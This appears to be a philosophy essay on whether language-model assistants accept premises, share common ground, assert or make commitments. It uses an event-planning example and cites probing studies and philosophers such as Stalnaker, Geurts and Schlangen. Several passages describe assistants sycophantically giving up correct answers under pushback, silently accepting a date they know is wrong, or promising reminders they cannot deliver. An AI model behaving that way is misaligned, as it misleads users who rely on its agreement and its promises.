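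Suppose the user writes, "Forget the 12th, I'm no longer sure of the date." The assistant had scheduled the rehearsal for Thursday the 11th because that was the day before the launch, so it no longer has a reason for that date. The guest list can stay the same because it never depended on the launch date. If the assistant keeps the rehearsal on the 11th, it has not dropped the premise. But it would go too far if it concluded that the launch is *not* on the 12th, since the user only said they were unsure.

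The best evidence that models can keep a premise apart from what they represent as true comes from role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have agreed that the "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. The researchers examined the models' internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones. When prompted to be the character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that character every time, but its internal representation of what is true hardly changed.

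Further training on 300 questions and answers written as Darwin made little difference. On the probe's scale from 0 (a typical falsehood) to 1 (a typical truth), false beliefs from Darwin's time moved up by only 0.05. In a version of the same model that had become broadly malicious after narrow training on bad answers, falsehoods about historical atrocities moved by 0.28. So the probe can detect a change in the model's outlook, and playing Darwin mostly doesn't produce one.

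Another of their results gives this view less support. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked the character-trained Llama questions that depended on a false claim it had just made, it reasoned from the claim only about a third of the time, compared with 82% for the malicious version. Accepting a premise requires using it, and a model that asserts the aether theory and then reasons as if there were no aether is closer to an actor reciting a line. But nobody had told these models to work from the claim, whereas the user in the launch example says "plan around that".

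Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that the separation can break down. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a pre-written transcript in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. On questions about that topic, the direction in the network that had marked correct answers as factual now marked incorrect ones as factual. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to zero on those questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general science. The representations barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun.

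The story was plainly fiction, but in the transcript the assistant itself had made the claims, and nothing labelled them as pretence. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the network's representations change to fit whatever role it is playing. In a scripted debate about whether language models are conscious, the representations switched back and forth as the speaker changed. They tested only a small set of conversations, but the results suggest that a model can more easily keep a premise separate from what it treats as true when a user writes "suppose the launch were on the 12th" than when the user talks for an hour as if it were.

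### When the assistant has the right date

Now suppose the user has the date wrong. Earlier in the thread, they uploaded the venue's booking confirmation, which gives Friday the 19th, and the assistant answers correctly if asked for the booked date. Then the user writes, "The launch is on Friday the 12th, so plan around that."

Bob could keep quiet because it didn't matter whether the man was drinking a martini. The assistant could likewise go along with the wrong date if the user only wanted a shorter welcome speech, because the date would just identify the event. But the user wants a plan and will hire a caterer for whatever day is in it, so an assistant that behaved like Bob would let the user hire one for the wrong Friday. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) argues that models should not silently accommodate false presuppositions, though earlier studies found that they often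 do, according to *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026).

Stalnaker's definition doesn't rule this behaviour out. If the assistant says "Understood", plans for the 12th and meets the belief clauses, then it is common ground that the launch is on the 12th, even though the assistant has better information. This result is surprising but probably right, because common ground explains how two parties build on each other's words, and they can do that even while one lets the other make a mistake. The assistant's fault is that it doesn't mention the confirmation.

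A good assistant would mention that the venue is booked for the 19th. The user might then reply, "I know, but I'm trying to get it moved. Plan for the 12th anyway." Neither now believes that the launch is on the 12th, but both accept it to prepare for a contingency, which is one of Stalnaker's own examples of acceptance without belief. The assistant schedules the rehearsal for the 11th, but if the user asks which date the venue has booked, it still answers the 19th. If the venue refuses to move the booking, the assistant drops the 12th and everything in the plan that depended on it.

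Current assistants can do all of this, at least in a short thread. It is natural to say that the assistant is assuming the 12th for the sake of the plan, and this description predicts its next steps well. If we said instead that it believes the launch is on the 12th, we would wrongly predict its answer about the booking. So acceptance explains some of an assistant's behaviour better than belief does, and anyone willing to explain that behaviour in terms of attitudes at all has a reason to say that the assistant accepts the date.

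### Reasons, choices and going along with everything

Philosophers who distinguish acceptance from belief often say acceptance is voluntary. Cohen, as Alston quotes him, defines it as having or adopting a policy of including a proposition among one's premises in a particular context, whether or not one feels it to be true. Nobody can decide to believe that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, but a football captain who can't be sure what the other team will do can decide to line up his defense on the premise that the next play will be a run up the middle. If acceptance requires a decision like that, the assistant can accept a premise only if it can make decisions.

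A model probably does not make choices in any full sense, but Stalnaker's definition of acceptance requires less than Cohen's. For Stalnaker, to accept a proposition is to treat it as true *for some reason*, and the assistant's behaviour does vary with reasons. It objected to the 12th while the date looked like a mistake, and went along with it once the user had explained. A sceptic will say that the explanation merely caused the change, as any other text might have. This is the same dispute as the one about prediction and belief, now applied to reasons, and it is no easier to settle.

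Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another, and that what a person accepts in this way may go beyond what they believe. Bratman (1999) reprinted the essay in *Faces of Intention*, with a summary that ties this to planning. Plans start out partial, people have to fill them in over time, and what they have already settled rules out some of the remaining options. In the launch plan, settling on the 12th rules out a band that is free only on the 13th.

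In that case, the user is under pressure because they have an event to organise, while the assistant loses nothing if the launch goes badly. This difference may matter less than it seems, because people often accept a premise only because someone asked them to. For example, a temp who will be gone by the end of the week can still work from the date in the brief.

A more serious problem is that some of these authors require more for acceptance than others. Bratman says that acceptance isn't mere supposition or pretence. Alston holds that the football captain could adopt his guess as a working hypothesis without accepting it, since acceptance involves a more positive attitude. Stalnaker counts assumptions as acceptance. An assistant that plans for a date it would deny if asked about the booking has at most a working hypothesis. The case for models therefore depends on Stalnaker's broad sense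 of acceptance, and showing that they accept a premise in that sense doesn't justify claiming that they have the stronger attitude Alston describes.

An assistant that agrees to anything poses a problem for this view. A notepad holds whatever date its owner writes in it, but nobody would say that the notepad accepts the date. Language models are known for being agreeable, and they sometimes give up correct answers when a user pushes back. If an assistant would have replied "Understood" to the 12th, the 19th or even the 31st of June, which doesn't exist, it is unclear whether its reply counts as accepting the date.

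An assistant that would agree to any date the user proposes still accepts the date if it then holds the whole plan to it. A good secretary also takes the date from the boss, and would have planned for the 19th if the boss had said the 19th. On Armstrong's account of common ground, this sensitivity to what the other party does is part of what makes a premise shared. Treating the 12th as true means ignoring the possibility that it is false, and so ruling out other dates. An assistant that agrees to the 12th and two messages later hires a caterer for the 15th has not ruled out any dates, so it is not treating any premise as true.

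Agreeableness also weakens the user's side of the common ground. If the assistant would have replied "Understood" to anything the user wrote, the reply gives the user no reason to believe that the assistant accepts the date. The rehearsal on Thursday the 11th is much better evidence that it does.

### Belief as the default, and the veiled bribe

Stalnaker returned to acceptance in 2014. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Geurts quotes him as saying that belief and common belief are the "default settings" for acceptance in conversation and for common ground. People normally accept what they believe, and accepting something without believing it is a special case. Geurts reads this as a mixed account, in which common ground consists mostly of mutual beliefs, along with some propositions that the parties jointly accept but don't mutually believe.

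The default creates a difficulty for models, because if the sceptic is right that they have no beliefs, every premise they accept is a special case and nothing in them corresponds to the normal one. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* makes a related objection, that acceptance is distinct from belief but depends on it. Bob can treat the Perrier as a martini because he has many beliefs about the man, about Alice and about why a correction isn't worth the trouble. A model with no beliefs would have no such basis for accepting a premise.

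This shows that appealing to acceptance doesn't avoid the debate about belief, but it doesn't show that models accept nothing. The assistant in the launch example uses the 12th in the plan but gives the 19th as the booked date. Its relation to the 12th depends on its relation to the 19th, whatever one calls that, in much the way that Bob's pretence depends on what he knows. Someone willing to speak of quasi-beliefs can say that the assistant quasi-believes the booked date is the 19th and accepts the 12th for the plan.

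Geurts also charges the 2014 account with contradicting itself. Suppose the police have stopped a driver for speeding, and the driver mentions being pressed for time and asks whether the two of them could sort the matter out on the spot. Both the driver and the officer know that this is an offer of a bribe, and each knows that the other knows. But neither will acknowledge it. Stalnaker allowed that something may be mutually believed in this way and still not be common ground, because one of the parties isn't prepared to draw on it in the conversation. Geurts objects that these claims can't all be true:

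1. Common ground is mutual acceptance.
2. Mutual belief entails mutual acceptance.
3. The driver and the officer mutually believe that the driver is offering a bribe.
4. That the driver is offering a bribe is not common ground.

The first three claims imply that the offer *is* common ground. The charge is sound as it stands, and the claim to give up is probably the second. The 2002 definition concerns what people accept *for the purpose of the conversation*, and the officer can be certain of the bribe and still refuse to treat it as a premise of this conversation. Bratman's earlier view allows for this, since what someone accepts in a context need not include everything they believe. Belief would then normally lead to conversational acceptance, as the word "default" suggests, but would not guarantee it.

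This repair suits language models fairly well. A model learns far more in training than any one conversation uses, and its context window may hold documents that nobody has mentioned since the first message. If believing something automatically meant accepting it, a user and a model that both had some fact stored would come close to having it as common ground. On the repaired view, common ground depends on which premises the two are prepared to use.

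### Sharing a premise without vouching for it

If this view is right, a model may share working premises with a user without endorsing them as true. "Understood" may simply mean that the assistant will base the plan on the 12th. The user can't treat it as confirmation that the 12th is correct, just as Alice can't cite Bob as a witness to the martini.

But people normally believe what they accept, so a bare "Understood" will sound like agreement that the date is right. An assistant that has seen the booking confirmation should say whether it believes the date or is only accepting it, for instance "I'll plan for the 12th, but the confirmation lists the 19th." This reply also gives the user grounds to believe that the assistant has accepted the premise, which the belief clauses require.

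The licence to rely on an accepted premise also ends with the conversation. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, require a good conversational AI to keep the common ground of different conversations separate. Stored memory makes this harder. If the product saves the note "The launch is on Friday the 12th", the model will treat the date as a fact in a later thread, because the note omits "suppose" and "for the sake of the plan". Summaries of a long thread carry the same risk, since a single word may be all that marks a statement as an assumption. Sterken and Kirkpatrick also want users to be able to ask a model what it takes the current context to be, which would let the user planning the launch check whether the 12th is still an assumption.

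Accepting the assistant's other two statements isn't enough to make them useful. The user didn't need the assistant in order to assume that the venue was free, and accepting the statement about a reminder doesn't cause one to be sent.

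## The view that common ground requires accountable commitment

When a colleague says that the venue is free, the user can plan on it and can also hold her to it. If another event already has the hall that day, the user can ask why she said it was free, and she can't excuse herself by saying she was only assuming it. Some theorists hold that common ground consists of commitments like this one between people, rather than of anything in their heads. On this view, a language model would not have to believe what it says to share common ground, but the user would have to be able to hold it to what it says.

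### A logic of commitments

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Geurts introduces the idea that people talk chiefly to create and adjust commitments. In his example, a passenger who gets into a taxi is committed to naming a destination and paying the fare, and the driver is committed to taking her there. The idea owes much to Robert Brandom, who argued in 1994 that someone who asserts something becomes committed to justifying it when challenged. Margaret Gilbert, who worked on promises, stressed that the person who receives a promise has a part in making it. Geurts turned such ideas into a small logic and defined common ground within it.

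The basic unit is the relation Cxy(*p*), which means that *x* is committed to *y* to the truth of *p*. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, quotes Geurts's fuller explanation: *x* has to act consistently with *p*, *y* is entitled to act on *p*, and if *y* does so and *p* turns out false, *y* may hold *x* responsible. Geurts calls commitments "social relations first and foremost, not psychological states", and allows that people can have them without suspecting it.

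Suppose Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof. If Barney goes along with this, each is now committed to the other to the truth of what Fred said. But Barney may doubt Fred's eyesight and ask, "Are you sure?" He then declines to share the commitment while still recognising that Fred has made one. Geurts keeps these two responses apart:

- Shared commitment: Cxy(*p*) and Cyx(*p*).
- Uptake: Cyx(Cxy(*p*)). Here *y* is committed to *x*, but only to the proposition that *x* is committed to *p*.

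(Geurts's own word for uptake is "acceptance", but it has nothing to do with Stalnaker's notion.)

The logic has a rule about uptake: if Cxy(*p*), then Cyx(Cxy(*p*)). So *x* has no commitment to *y* unless *y* takes it up. Gilbert's work on promises supports this. If Fred says "I'll mow the lawn" and Wilma answers that he must be joking, because he has never mowed it, there is no promise she can hold him to. In Gilbert's view, even "I hear you" would not be enough, because Wilma has to do "something of an accepting".

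Another rule is *stacking*: if Cxy(*p*), then Cxy(Cxy(*p*)). Someone committed to *p* is also committed to being committed to *p*. A colleague who has told the user that the venue is free can't then deny that she is answerable for that claim.

Geurts then builds levels, as other theorists did with beliefs. Two parties are at level 1 when they share a commitment to *p*, and at level *n* + 1 when they share a commitment to the proposition that they have reached level *n*. If they reach every level, the commitment is mutual, and *p* is common ground. Let *x* be the user, *y* a human colleague, and *p* the proposition that the launch is on the 12th. If they share a commitment to *p*, they reach level 2 like this:

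1. Cxy(*p*). (Given.)
2. Cyx(*p*). (Given.)
3. Cyx(Cxy(*p*)). (From 1, by uptake.)
4. Cxy(Cyx(*p*)). (From 2, by uptake.)
5. Cxy(Cxy(*p*)). (From 1, by stacking.)
6. Cyx(Cyx(*p*)). (From 2, by stacking.)
7. Cxy(Cxy(*p*) and Cyx(*p*)). (From 4 and 5, if commitments to two things add up to a commitment to both.)
8. Cyx(Cxy(*p*) and Cyx(*p*)). (From 3 and 6, in the same way.)

Lines 7 and 8 together make up level 2. Repeating the steps with the level-1 proposition in place of *p* gives level 3, and so on without end. Shared commitment and mutual commitment therefore coincide, which is Geurts's first theorem.

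The Stanford entry attributes this theorem to uptake alone, but lines 5 and 6 need stacking. Uptake always brings in the other party, so repeating it gives Cyx(Cxy(*p*)), then Cxy(Cyx(Cxy(*p*))), and never puts the same party twice in a row. The theorem still holds on the entry's definition, but it also requires stacking, which Geurts accepts anyway. Geurts's 2019 paper may not have had this problem. Semeijn's *Common ground: In sensu composito or in sensu diviso* summarises that paper's series as Cxy(*p*), Cyx(*p*), Cyx(Cxy(*p*)), Cxy(Cyx(*p*)) and so on. The parties alternate at every step, so uptake alone generates the whole series.

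His second theorem covers the case where Barney doubts there was a squirrel. Fred is committed to what he said, so by stacking he is also committed to being committed to it. By uptake, Barney is committed to Fred's being committed to it. They therefore share a commitment to the proposition *that Fred is committed to there having been a squirrel*. By the first theorem, this proposition is common ground even though the proposition that there was a squirrel is not, so on this account even a disagreement adds to common ground.

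The result depends on whom the commitments are owed to. Geurts (2024), in *Notes to Common Ground in Pragmatics*, mentions a looser definition on which two people share a commitment if each has it to the same third party. The user and the colleague may each have told the caterer that the launch is on the 12th without discussing the date with each other. Both would have to answer to the caterer if the date were wrong, but not to each other. They would be in much the same position as Fred and Barney after Betty's separate emails.

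### Endless commitments, and lies

The levels of commitment go on forever, as the levels of belief did, but this is harmless because people can have a commitment without storing it. A user who says that the launch is on the 12th is committed to its not being on the 13th, the 14th or any other date, and has probably considered none of them. Geurts objected to the endless levels of belief because people don't have every belief they are entitled to. People are, however, committed to every claim the rules bind them to, and they only need beliefs about the few commitments that matter in practice.

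Harris objects with a case in which two people both misremember a conversation and think that one of them asserted the opposite of what she actually asserted. On Geurts's theory, her original commitment would still exist and could still be common ground, but it would not affect what either of them does. Harris concludes that speakers have good reason to care more about what their listeners believe than about commitments as such. This is a fair objection to explaining conversation by commitments alone. It does not undermine the answer to the problem of infinity, since the higher levels were never supposed to guide anyone's actions. It also means that an assistant's commitments would have to affect what it does next, which they can do as long as the earlier messages are in the context window.

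Lying shows that commitment to *p* doesn't require belief in *p*. If Fred tells Wilma he has fed the cat when he knows he hasn't, he is as committed as if he had been sincere, so she can blame him when she finds the bowl empty. Van der Leer (2026), in *Commitments, beliefs and expectations in conversation*, adds cases in which nobody is trying to deceive. A trader in Marrakech tells a customer that a souvenir costs 100 dirham. Both know this is an opening bid, so he doesn't believe the souvenir costs that much or expect her to believe it. But he has to act as if it were worth that much, and to justify the price if she asks.

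People can also convey a belief without committing themselves to it. Van der Leer borrows a well-known example in which a professor writes in a letter of recommendation that the student has nice handwriting. Any reader will gather that the professor thinks poorly of the student, but the professor can truthfully deny having said so. The driver who hinted at a bribe did the same. On the commitment view, his offer was not common ground because he avoided any commitment the officer could hold him to.

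Geurts doesn't separate commitment from belief entirely, since he thinks that people normally believe what they commit themselves to and that lies are the exception. Lying shows that a speaker can be committed to *p* without believing *p*, but a sceptic can still insist that only something capable of belief can be committed to *p*. A liar does have beliefs, including the belief that what he says is false. The philosopher Bernard Williams tied assertion to *deciding* to say something that may or may not match what one believes, and a liar makes that decision. Most opponents of machine assertion who start from commitment make a different demand, about what a speaker stands to lose.

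### What a model has to lose

If Cxy(*p*) means that *y* may hold *x* responsible, *x* has to be something that others can hold responsible. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, apply a similar test to language models. They argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Models trained only to continue text don't meet the first condition, though models trained further to give correct answers may. Butlin and Viebahn hold that even these further-trained models are not open to sanction, because assertion is a social practice whose norms apply only to those who stand to lose something by breaking them.

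Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions for being open to sanction:

- Others keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is. Butlin and Viebahn also grant that some chatbots may be sensitive to this, because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings partly reflect how credible the answers seem. But they see no good reason to think that a chatbot is worse off when it loses credibility.

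Butlin and Viebahn defend this last condition with the example of a thermometer. People can press a button on it when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy, and it responds. But it would be odd to say that the thermometer asserts that it is 20 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that a system also needs interests that a loss of credibility can damage. They don't define interests, but they suggest that to have them a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. They find little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

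If the assistant in the launch example is wrong about the venue, the user may stop trusting it and cancel the subscription, which would cost the company a little money. But it is hard to name anything the assistant itself would lose.

Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers*, reaches a similar verdict by asking what kind of thing can be committed at all:

1. Assertion requires personhood.
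2. Language models do not possess personhood.
3. So language models do not assert.

Schlangen points out that one can run this argument in reverse. Someone who keeps the first premise but is sure that models do assert has to conclude that models are persons. Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on which premise seems more certain. Schlangen chooses the original argument and supports it with the notion of commitment. To assert something is to take on a commitment, and "if it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment". Consequences matter to a person because a person is an individual with reasons to look after itself. A chatbot, by contrast, has an owner, and its operators can back it up and restore it. It also isn't clear whether "it" refers to a single copy or to the type. Schlangen thinks no improvement in a chatbot's behaviour would make up for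 this.

Many users would find it equally obvious that the assistant told them something about the venue and that it is not a person. If they are right on both counts, the premise the two arguments share is false. That premise is doubtful anyway, since companies and governments also make commitments. Schlangen answers that a company's legal personhood ultimately depends on natural persons, such as its chief executive, and doubts that any chief executive is willing to answer for a chatbot in this way. This reply moves the question from the model to the people behind it, and the idea that a chatbot speaks as a company's proxy has its own difficulties.

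Schlangen's case is strongest on what the listener loses. A person who learns something from someone else can usually refer a challenge back to them. If the caterer asks how the user knows that the venue is free, the user can say "my colleague checked", and the caterer can take it up with the colleague. If the assistant was the source, the user can still name it, but that doesn't lead the caterer to anyone who has to justify the claim. Schlangen accepts that the assistant's statement can change what the user believes. But it doesn't entitle the user to the belief as a colleague's word would, and a user who hasn't noticed the difference will end up answering for the claim alone.

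Schlangen considers whether the missing consequences could come from elsewhere. If Claude gives bad answers, people may stop using it, and Anthropic may retrain it. In Schlangen's view this gives "some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate". A commitment is made by one party to another, and retraining a model after thousands of complaints improves the product for later users without helping the person whose launch has no venue.

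Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, calls this loss a responsibility gap. Philosophers already use the term for cases where a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon does harm and no one seems to be responsible. Löhr argues that chatbots create a new kind. Statements and promises always generate commitments for one party and entitlements for another, so when a chatbot appears to make one, the user appears to gain a claim against someone. In Geurts's notation, there is a *y* and a *p* but no obvious *x*. Löhr thinks that responsibility is best attributed to the chatbot itself, and that this leads to a dilemma. Either we are fundamentally mistaken about the output and these machines don't speak, or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility to cover them.

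The definition of responsibility could easily be broadened, but the test is whether the user would then have anyone to turn to about the venue. If being responsible only means being the right thing to blame, the user is no better off, whereas a definition that includes correction or compensation would make a practical difference. Löhr's dilemma is therefore most pressing for those who already agree with Schlangen that a commitment must have consequences to count as one.

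### Whether a speaker has to care

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from what a good speaker gives the listener. In the best cases, Almotahari argues, a speaker passes on knowledge because she wants to get things right for the person she is talking to. Almotahari calls this attitude "discursive respect" and defines it as a disposition to give one's partner's goal in the conversation its proper weight, and to act accordingly. The argument is:

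1. Being a cooperative speaker requires discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To make assertions, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the most successful human assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models are unable to make assertions.

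Line 2 is the obvious one to dispute, since an assistant that plans around the 12th seems to give the user's goal considerable weight. Almotahari defends it by drawing on moral philosophy. When two people work together and one respects the other, the other owes respect in return, because taking the benefit without returning it would be "mooching". If a language model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it respect too. Almotahari maintains that they don't, and infers that the model has no discursive respect for them.

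This defence is only as strong as the conviction that people owe nothing to a model. Someone unsure about that could reverse the argument, as with Schlangen's, and conclude that if models turned out to be cooperative, we would have discovered a new duty.

The argument is also less relevant to commitment than to the passing on of knowledge. Fred had no respect for Wilma's goals when he lied to her about the cat, yet he was committed to what he said. Almotahari can reply that commitment requires only the ability to speak cooperatively, which Fred has. But that reply needs a further argument to show why the ability should commit a speaker who isn't using it and may never use it with this listener.

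### Keeping score of what a model says

The best reply to these critics starts from what a listener can do with a speaker's claims. Williams and Bayne say that people expect someone who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain why she thinks it true, not flatly contradict it a moment later, and withdraw it if it proves to be unsupported. They find that advanced chatbots meet all of these expectations "to an impressive degree", but call this an early form of assertion rather than full assertion. Anyone who understands commitment as Brandom did can draw a stronger conclusion.

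Brandom compared conversation to a game in which the players keep score of who is committed to what. Linguists have modeled this scorekeeping in detail. In a 2010 model by Farkas and Bruce, which van der Leer describes, each participant has a list of commitments, and a "Table" holds whatever is currently at issue. A speaker who asserts *p* adds it to her own list and puts it on the Table. If the listener confirms it, *p* is added to the listener's list too and becomes part of the common ground.

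This score is easy to keep for a chat with an assistant. When the user says the launch is on the 12th, that date goes on the user's list and on the Table. When the assistant replies "Understood", the date goes on the assistant's list too. If the assistant later proposes a rehearsal on the 14th, the user can point out that this is after the launch, and the assistant will probably apologise and move it. This procedure doesn't refer to interests. Researchers who design systems of several software agents have also used formal commitments to track the state of the agents' exchanges, without assuming that the agents care about breaking them.

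Brandom's own account makes it harder to object that a list of commitments is just bookkeeping and binds nobody. In a passage that Schlangen quotes, Brandom calls statuses such as commitment "creatures of the practical attitudes of the members of a linguistic community". If people become committed because others treat them as committed, then a community that treated assistants the same way might make them committed too. A critic can reply that treating someone as committed includes being ready to sanction them, and that people also scold their printers without making them committed to anything. The two sides then disagree again about whether a sanction has to hurt.

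The thermometer example doesn't show that assertion requires interests. A thermometer has no interests, but it also can't explain why it reads 20 degrees, answer the objection that it is standing in the sun, or withdraw one reading while defending another. Either lack could explain why we don't credit it with assertions. A better test would be a device that has no interests but can do all of these things. A chatbot may be such a device, but opinions are divided on whether chatbots make assertions.

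Young children also pose a problem for the requirement that speakers have interests at stake. Williams and Bayne observe that losing credibility is not bad for a toddler in any robust sense, and that toddlers don't guard their reputations as adults do. Yet toddlers learn from correction, such as being told that an animal is a rhinoceros and not a dinosaur. Butlin and Viebahn could accept this and say that toddlers don't yet assert things. They could add that toddlers have many other interests and will soon have an interest in their credibility too.

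The strength of the scorekeeping reply depends on what it means to hold someone responsible. It may mean demanding reasons and corrections, which a user can usually get from an assistant. It may also mean making the speaker face a penalty, which a user can't do to an assistant. Geurts's definition is ambiguous between the two. When two parties are drawing up a plan, reasons and corrections are mostly enough, because they keep the plan consistent and let either side repair it. Penalties matter more when the listener is about to spend money on the speaker's word and can't check it. The scorekeeping reply is therefore convincing for claims that the two can test and revise as they go along, and much less so for claims that the user has to take on trust.

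Even for testable claims, a defence is only useful if it is connected to the facts. A model that never looked at a calendar can still fluently describe checking one. Schlangen makes the same point about asking chatbots to name their sources, arguing that a source a model states is as unreliable as the claim it is meant to support. How consistently models stand by what they have said is also an empirical question.

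Common ground needs commitments in both directions, so the model would have to be *y*, who receives a commitment, as well as *x*, who makes one. As *y*, it would be entitled to act on the user's word and to hold the user responsible if it was false. An assistant can object that the user gave a different date earlier, but few people would think they had let it down by getting the date wrong. The uptake rule creates a problem for the critics, though. If *x* has no commitment to *y* unless *y* is committed to recognising it, and an assistant can't be committed to anything, then the user can't be committed to the assistant. Telling it the date would be like writing the date in a diary. This position is consistent, but it doesn't fit the way people correct themselves to an assistant, or accept its complaint that they have changed the date without saying so.

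### What the view implies for the launch

"Understood" could express uptake alone, which would commit the assistant only to the user's having set the date as the 12th. Once the assistant relies on that date to schedule the rehearsal for the 11th, a scorekeeper will count the date as common ground. Butlin and Viebahn's conditions rule this out because the assistant faces no penalty if it forgets the 12th. But this matters little to the user, who can see the plan, catch any mistake in it and have it corrected. A commitment without a penalty comes closer to being good enough for the date than for any other part of the example.

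The commitment view is most useful for "I have checked that the venue is free". A colleague who said this without having looked would be committed to having checked and to the venue being free, and she would owe the user an explanation whether she had lied or confused two venues. A scorekeeper can add both claims to the assistant's list of commitments and ask for the booking record. On the critics' view, the user is not entitled to rely on either claim but may still learn something from the assistant, as one learns the time from a clock that is usually right. Both sides give the same practical advice. Schlangen recommends discharging such commitments as soon as possible, because a wrong answer does less harm when it is tested quickly. If the assistant shows the calendar entry along with the sentence, the user does not have to take its word.

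Nothing in the thread can test the reminder in this way. Geurts distinguishes a promise's commitments about what one later *says* from its commitments about what one later *does*. Fred's promise to mow the lawn commits him to mowing it, and also to not telling people that he won't. An assistant can keep the commitment about what it says by speaking of the reminder as settled until the conversation ends. Keeping the commitment about what it does depends on software that may not exist. The user has probably done the "something of an accepting" that Gilbert requires, perhaps by writing "great, thanks", and may have put away their own diary as a result. If next week passes without a reminder, the user can reopen the thread and complain, and will very likely get an apology. Even on the scorekeeper's more generous view, that is all the user can get from the assistant, and it comes after the reminder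 was needed.

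## Intermediate views: speaking for a company, pretence and early forms of assertion

If an assistant writes "I will remind you next week" and later apologises instead of sending the reminder, the user may well complain to the company that runs it. That would be natural even though nobody at the company wrote the sentence. Several philosophers have looked for a position between treating the model as a full party to the conversation and treating it as a mere imitation of one. They want to explain why talking to a model works so much like talking to a person, without crediting the model with everything a person has. They write mostly about assertion, so readers have to infer what their views imply for common ground.

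### The child and the bag of flour

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, imagines a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to the shop for whole wheat flour. He doesn't know the price or remember the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa chooses the words, but she is acting for Bart, and any question about why they bought whole wheat flour goes to him. Nickel calls this proxy speech and argues that computers are capable of it. The machine supplies the words and their content, while the person or company that deploys it is responsible for the acts performed with them, such as stating or promising something.

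Nickel was writing about systems like route planners, a decade before chatbots became common. Even those systems did more than pass on a message, since probably nobody had ever thought through the more than one hundred steps in Google's driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk. Nickel also thinks machines can be insincere in a sense, for example when a coffee chain pays the engineers of a navigation system to send drivers past its shops. But Nickel thinks it would be absurd to hold the computer itself accountable.

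If the assistant is like Lisa, the user seems to have common ground with the operator. It would contain whatever the operator has authorised the assistant to state or agree to, and the user could challenge the operator about any of it. This inference works best on the commitment view, which needed an *x* for "*x* is committed to *y*", because a company can make commitments. It works less well if common ground requires beliefs about what the other party accepts. Suppose the shopkeeper tells Lisa that the shop will close early tomorrow. Bart doesn't know this until she comes home and tells him. But when the user tells the assistant that the launch is on the 12th, perhaps nobody at the company will ever find out.

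Williams and Bayne raise two objections that they consider potentially fatal. The first is that Lisa clearly speaks for Bart, but a typical chatbot has no such principal. The second is that an algorithm produces a chatbot's answers without direct human involvement, unlike a recorded "Please mind the gap" or a phone reading out a text message from one's brother. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a case with a clearer principal, where a police department has an AI system issue traffic fines and stands behind all of them. Williams and Bayne reply that this covers only organisations that have endorsed their system's outputs in advance. A venue that runs its own booking assistant could be in that position, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant has probably not endorsed anything about the venue.

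Nickel partly anticipated this by allowing that nobody may be responsible for what a machine says. A company might sell airline tickets through a dialogue system that still quotes the old fares after a price rise, then claim that the agreements don't bind it because they don't reflect its intentions. Nickel expects legal and institutional norms to partly settle when a computer speaks for someone. If so, the user can't tell from the conversation alone whether the assistant speaks for anyone.

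The other objection, which Williams and Bayne take from Butlin and Viebahn, is a dilemma. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit and asserts nothing. A spokesperson with more freedom makes assertions about what the principal believes, and so needs the abilities that any asserter needs. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it is more than a conduit. But if it is a spokesperson, we still have to ask whether it can assert anything. This difficulty is easy to miss in the flour example, because an eight-year-old can already make assertions of her own.

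The dilemma matters less if we only want someone to take responsibility for the output. A police department can take responsibility for a fine whether or not the machine that issued it asserted anything. But Löhr points out that the commitments and entitlements in speech are directed at the particular speakers. A user who objects to a rehearsal on the 14th is asking the assistant to fix the plan, which a distant company is poorly placed to do.

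Proxy speech fits best when the assistant speaks *for the user*. Leighton notes in *Do LLMs Speak?* that when people ask a model to draft an email, they plainly have a communicative intention, though it is not inside the model. If the assistant writes to the caterer that the launch is on the 12th, the user is the principal, knows the date and can answer questions about it. The common ground is then between the user and the caterer.

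### Talk as make-believe

Like Hattangadi and Schoubye, Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes a chatbot's output to be literally meaningless, and asks how people can still learn things from it. Mallory argues that they are usually playing a game of make-believe, a notion from the philosopher Kendall Walton, rather than being deluded. Real objects serve as props in such a game and determine what the players are to imagine. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience is to imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. In the same way, a string of text can make it appropriate to imagine that someone has spoken. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) identifies the props as the prompts and outputs, and holds that the user imagines an agent with beliefs and communicative intentions that can make assertions.

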